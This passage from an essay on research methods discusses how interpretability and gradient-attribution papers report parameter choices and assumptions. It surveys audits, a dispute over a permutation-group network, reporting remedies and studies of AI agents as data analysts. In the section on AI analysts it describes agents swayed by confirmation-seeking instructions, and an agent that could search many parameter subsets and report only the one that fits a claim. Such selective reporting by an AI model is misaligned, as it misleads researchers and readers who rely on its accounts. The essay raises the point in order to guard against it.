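Mahale's criterion is for companies that file explanations with a regulator. Research papers have no comparable rule, and some disclose their parameter choices more fully than others. Grosse and colleagues stated their choice and its likely drawback, but some earlier attribution papers didn't state which layer they used, so readers had to find it in the code. There seems to be no audit of how interpretability papers report their parameter subsets. The closest is an audit of the assumptions behind these papers' causal claims.

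### An audit of ten papers

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined claims that part of a model causes a behaviour. Such claims need identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence supports this cause and no other. For example, if replacing one attention head's output changes the model's answer, the head explains the behaviour only if the replacement did not also activate a parallel route.

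One person coded ten papers, chosen deliberately to cover several methods, on four questions:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and name what supports it? | 0 | 2 (explicit claim, no support named) | 8 (claim only implied) |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does the paper test whether an assumption might be false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
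| Does it offer a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The last question is about measures such as faithfulness, on which several different circuits can score well. The two papers that kept these issues separate were both written to criticise validation methods.

Some of Lin and Liu's coding seems harsh. They say that the study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways, but that study found the backup heads that take over when the name mover heads are turned off.

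Two people then coded 30 papers and again found none with a dedicated section on identification assumptions. This adds little evidence, because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and such a section would be in the main text. The audit's headline figure, the number of papers that substituted a validation score for assumptions, was 19 or 26, depending on which defensible method Lin and Liu used to resolve disagreements between the coders. The safest conclusion is that explicit statements of assumptions were rare in the ten papers that someone read in full.

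Lin and Liu want authors to include a section that states whether a claim is causal, names the strategy that supports it, numbers the assumptions, tests or stresses each one, and explains how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed. They accept that such sections could become boilerplate. In a gradient study, one assumption would be that the omitted parameters do not change the conclusion, and this assumption is unusually easy to test.

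### Two accounts of one network

Stating assumptions may not be enough when researchers disagree about what a network is doing. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for reform on two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same small network.

The network learns to combine permutations. It receives two reorderings of five items and has to name the single reordering, out of 120, that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that it does this by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can represent each permutation a by a matrix ρ(a), so that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs a and b, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and gives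 each candidate answer c the score

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is highest when the three matrices multiply to the identity, as they do when c is the right answer. Scores of this kind for two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing the parts of the network that the account said were important also destroyed its performance.

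Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that the network sorts permutations into classes called cosets, such as all those that put item 5 in first place. In their account, a neuron adds one number for the first input to another for the second, and the sum is zero exactly when the combined permutation belongs to a particular class. For example, the inputs might contribute 4 and −4, or 2 and −2. A nonzero sum rules the class out, and 25 such classes are enough to identify every permutation.

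Over 99% of neurons in 228 networks fitted this pattern to some degree. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a one-dimensional special case, and argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. They also changed the network in ways that should matter if their account was right. The neurons normally output zero when the sum of the two numbers is negative, which loses information about whether the numbers cancelled. Replacing this rule with the absolute value, for instance, kept accuracy at 100% and cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

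A third study, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), found that both papers had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. It showed that the matrices in the first account permute a small set of vectors, and that the neurons are built from pairs of these vectors. A neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions.

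Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning each one into a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network, ideally faster than trying every input. On 100 networks, the coset explanation never proved more than 0%. The new explanation proved nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. A proof of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset paper's interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not explain, and the results went in the same direction, so passing those tests was weak evidence for the coset explanation.

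Lan and colleagues attribute the conflict to inconsistent methods. That is only partly right, since the first two papers used the same task, architecture and training setup but differed in what the researchers looked for in the weights. Repeating the analyses under many different settings would probably not have resolved the dispute, because nobody had yet proposed the better explanation.

The proposed remedy is a public platform where researchers would keep reviewing papers after publication. It would collect replications, negative results and partial results that now get lost in forum posts and private messages, and its users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. Another tool would record which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on, and alert people who follow the claim when one of them fails. This record could have shown doubts about the coset interventions beside every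 claim that relied on those interventions. Nobody has tested the platform, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it needs active users, which it does not yet have. Researchers currently get little credit for checking other people's work.

### Four remedies compared

Researchers can adopt other remedies without waiting for a platform.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Extra computation | What it misses |
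|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | Choosing the parameters after seeing the result | None | Results under other defensible choices |
| Shared benchmark | Each paper choosing its own tasks and metric | Repeated runs across tasks, models and sizes | Effects of the benchmark's own choices |
| Full multiverse | Hiding combinations that change the conclusion | Very little with stored dot products, but thousands of searches for circuits | Options that nobody listed |
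| Short sensitivity table | Hiding a result's dependence on one group | One extra result per row | Changes that appear only when two choices change together |

*Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI conferences and journals do not require pre-registration, and that researchers in other fields find it stressful and slow but recommend it overall. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives a reason to adopt it for behavioural tests of language models. Its simulation measured anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, under 2,430 specifications. Depending on the specification, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could also pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check.

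Under Vaccaro's template, researchers report the exact checkpoint, any quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) and the history of pilot runs. The pilot history would be especially important for gradient studies of public models, because anyone can compute the result before registering the analysis.

Two recent papers show how to report a pre-registration honestly. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) wrote out three possible outcomes before extending a pilot from 40 neurons to 400, and it lists the analyses it did not register.

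The best-known shared benchmark in this area comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*. It fixes four tasks, the corrupted prompts and the metric, and it scores submissions on a private test set. It also prevents a single size threshold from deciding which circuit-finding method looks best. If C_k is the circuit that a method finds when allowed a share k of the model's edges, and f is its faithfulness, the two scores are

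CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR is higher when circuits perform the task well. CMD is lower when they behave like the full model, so it also penalises circuits that outperform the full model. Mueller and colleagues estimate both metrics from circuits of ten sizes, ranging from 0.1% to 100% of the edges.

This solves the threshold problem but introduces another choice. The score weights equal ranges of k equally, so half of it comes from circuits with more than half of the edges, and a hundredth from circuits with less than 1%. A method that finds excellent small circuits could rank below one that finds good large ones. The benchmark covers circuits and features, but not gradient similarity or weight statistics. For training data attribution, Quirke and colleagues' retrained models could serve the same purpose.

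Benchmarks can still encourage more stable methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well in a competition based on MIB.

The computation needed for a full multiverse varies widely. Mahale's grid had 15,840 specifications, most of which required substantial computation. With stored dot products, each new subset of parameters requires only a few additions, but the number of subsets grows quickly. Hinterleitner and colleagues' 113 groups can form about 10³⁴ subsets, so researchers still have to choose which subsets to include.

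A sensitivity table avoids this problem by changing one choice at a time, but it can miss a change of sign that appears only when two choices change together. In the earlier example about arithmetic, code and news, the result was +8.5 with every parameter, +3.5 without the embeddings, +4.0 with only the middle layers, and +6.0 without the experts. Leaving out the embeddings and also keeping only the middle layers gave −1.0, but a table with only the first four results would suggest that the result is always positive.

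### Multiverses run by AI analysts

AI agents can now run whole analyses, which makes large multiverse analyses practical. Two studies from 2026 tested this on social science and business data.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and left the other decisions to them. The study covered three questions, which were whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. Four language models each worked under five sets of instructions, which ranged from telling the agent the hypothesis was implausible to encouraging it to search for a supporting result. One of the four models, with separate instructions to act as an auditor, checked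 the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303.

On the television question, estimates from approved runs ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the most confirmation-seeking instructions and 21% under the most sceptical, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

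In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents estimate trends in six measures of market quality from the same ten years of trading data. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. For one measure of market efficiency, the median trend was +1.6% with absolute values and −0.6% with signed values.

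Written reviews by other agents left the spread almost unchanged. Showing the agents five highly rated reports sharply reduced the spread among those using the same type of measure, but mostly because they copied the reports. Agreement among AI analysts can therefore be weak evidence that they have found the best analysis. AI analysts can also overlook the same methods, as all 150 agents fitted a trend line, while 58% of human teams on a similar task had calculated relative changes.

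Gao and Xiao then switched to a more structured design, in which one agent listed the defensible choices in a published paper, another rejected the invalid ones before seeing any estimates, and others ran the analyses and checked the code. Across ten papers and 1,755 specifications, the share that kept both the direction and the statistical significance of the published finding ranged from 0% to 78%. Direction was usually more robust than significance. The papers discussed many of the most consequential choices only briefly or not at all, and five papers made a specific claim about robustness that their own data did not support.

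These percentages depend on the model that makes the list. When a model from a second company repeated the whole exercise, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one of the other four, 46% of the second model's specifications supported the finding, compared with 10% of the original ones, because the second model left out one important control.

The cost was $28 to $96 per paper. At that price, an author can easily test a result before publication, but can also run hundreds of analyses and report only one. Selective reporting is a particular risk in gradient studies, because an agent with stored dot products could search thousands of parameter subsets in minutes, pick the one that best supports a claim, and then give a sensible reason for choosing it. The paper would look the same as one whose authors had chosen that subset in advance.

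Bertran and colleagues argue that authors should publish their exact prompts along with the code and data, and report the range of results. Readers may also need to compare the code with the text. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that extracts decisions from many AI-written analyses and flags "silent decisions", which appear in the code but not in the write-up. In interpretability, a typical silent decision would be a line of code that skips every normalisation layer. The tool builds its list of choices from the code because fixed lists leave things out. In Bertran and colleagues' runs, about a third of the 1,120 extracted items did not fit that study's original categories.

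### A minimum report

The cases in earlier sections suggest six things that a gradient or weight study should report. Most of them need only a sentence or a few numbers.

1. The exact parameter subset, including the checkpoint and whether the model ties its embeddings. "All parameters except the embeddings" is ambiguous, because it may or may not include the unembedding. Vaccaro's template asks for similar detail about models.
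2. The subset's share of the model's parameters and of its squared gradient norm. These can differ greatly, as the biases in Yeh and colleagues' news classifier showed. A study of weight changes can give the share of the total squared change instead.
3. The reason for leaving out the rest. Saving memory, a limit of the method and a deliberately narrower question are different reasons, and only the last makes the omitted parameters irrelevant to the claim.
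4. The result for the complement (everything left out), and for the whole model with each group removed in turn. This answers Lin and Liu's request to show how a conclusion changes if an assumption fails.
5. The numerical precision, and any tolerance for counting a weight as changed. In reinforcement learning, these choices decided whether the updates looked sparse or dense.
6. A null baseline, which shows what the method finds when there should be nothing to find. Lan and colleagues list missing checks of this kind among the field's common pitfalls, and suggest random models, scrambled labels and shuffled weights. If the subset is a small selection of weights, random subsets of the same size are another useful baseline.

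Only the fourth item could require substantial computing resources. Gradient similarity needs few if dot products are stored, and a researcher short of memory can process one group at a time. Extending methods that store curvature matrices takes more resources, so studies that use them could report the complement on a small sample of examples.

### The report filled in

Suppose a team claims that chess commentary and mathematical proofs have similar gradients in a model with one billion parameters. The team averaged the gradients for each kind of text, compared the two averages using only the attention and MLP weights, and found a cosine of 0.25. Each full average gradient has a squared norm of 100, and both divide it among the groups in the same way:

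| Group | In the team's subset | Share of parameters | Share of squared norm | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | No | 10% | 10% | −1 | −0.10 |
| Attention | Yes | 20% | 20% | +8 | +0.40 |
| MLPs | Yes | 60% | 20% | +2 | +0.10 |
| Unembedding | No | 10% | 50% | −5 | −0.10 |

The team's minimum report could then read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subset | Attention and MLP matrices in all 24 layers, with their normalisation weights, from the final public checkpoint; embeddings not tied |
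| Share | 80% of parameters, 40% of squared gradient norm |
| Reason for leaving out the rest | To keep shared tokens from driving the similarity |
| Complement | −6/60 = −0.10 |
| Whole model | 4/100 = +0.04 |
| Without the embedding table | 5/90 = +0.06 |
| Without attention | −4/80 = −0.05 |
| Without MLPs | 2/80 = +0.03 |
| Without the unembedding | 9/50 = +0.18 |
| Precision and tolerance | 32-bit gradients from bf16 weights; no tolerance, because the study counts no changed weights |
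| Null baseline, same subset | Chess and unrelated texts of the same length: −0.05 to +0.08 in 50 samples; chess and proofs in ten untrained copies of the model: +0.03 to +0.07 |

The similarity of 0.25 is well above both baselines, but the original claim is too broad. The subset has most of the parameters but less than half of the squared gradient norm, and the similarity in the rest of the model is slightly negative. Removing attention is the only single change that makes the overall result negative. A claim that the two kinds of text have similar gradients in the attention layers would fit these numbers much better, although the team should first compute a baseline for attention alone. The four groups form only 15 possible subsets, so the team could also publish results for all of them to check whether any combination of two changes reverses the sign when neither change does so alone.
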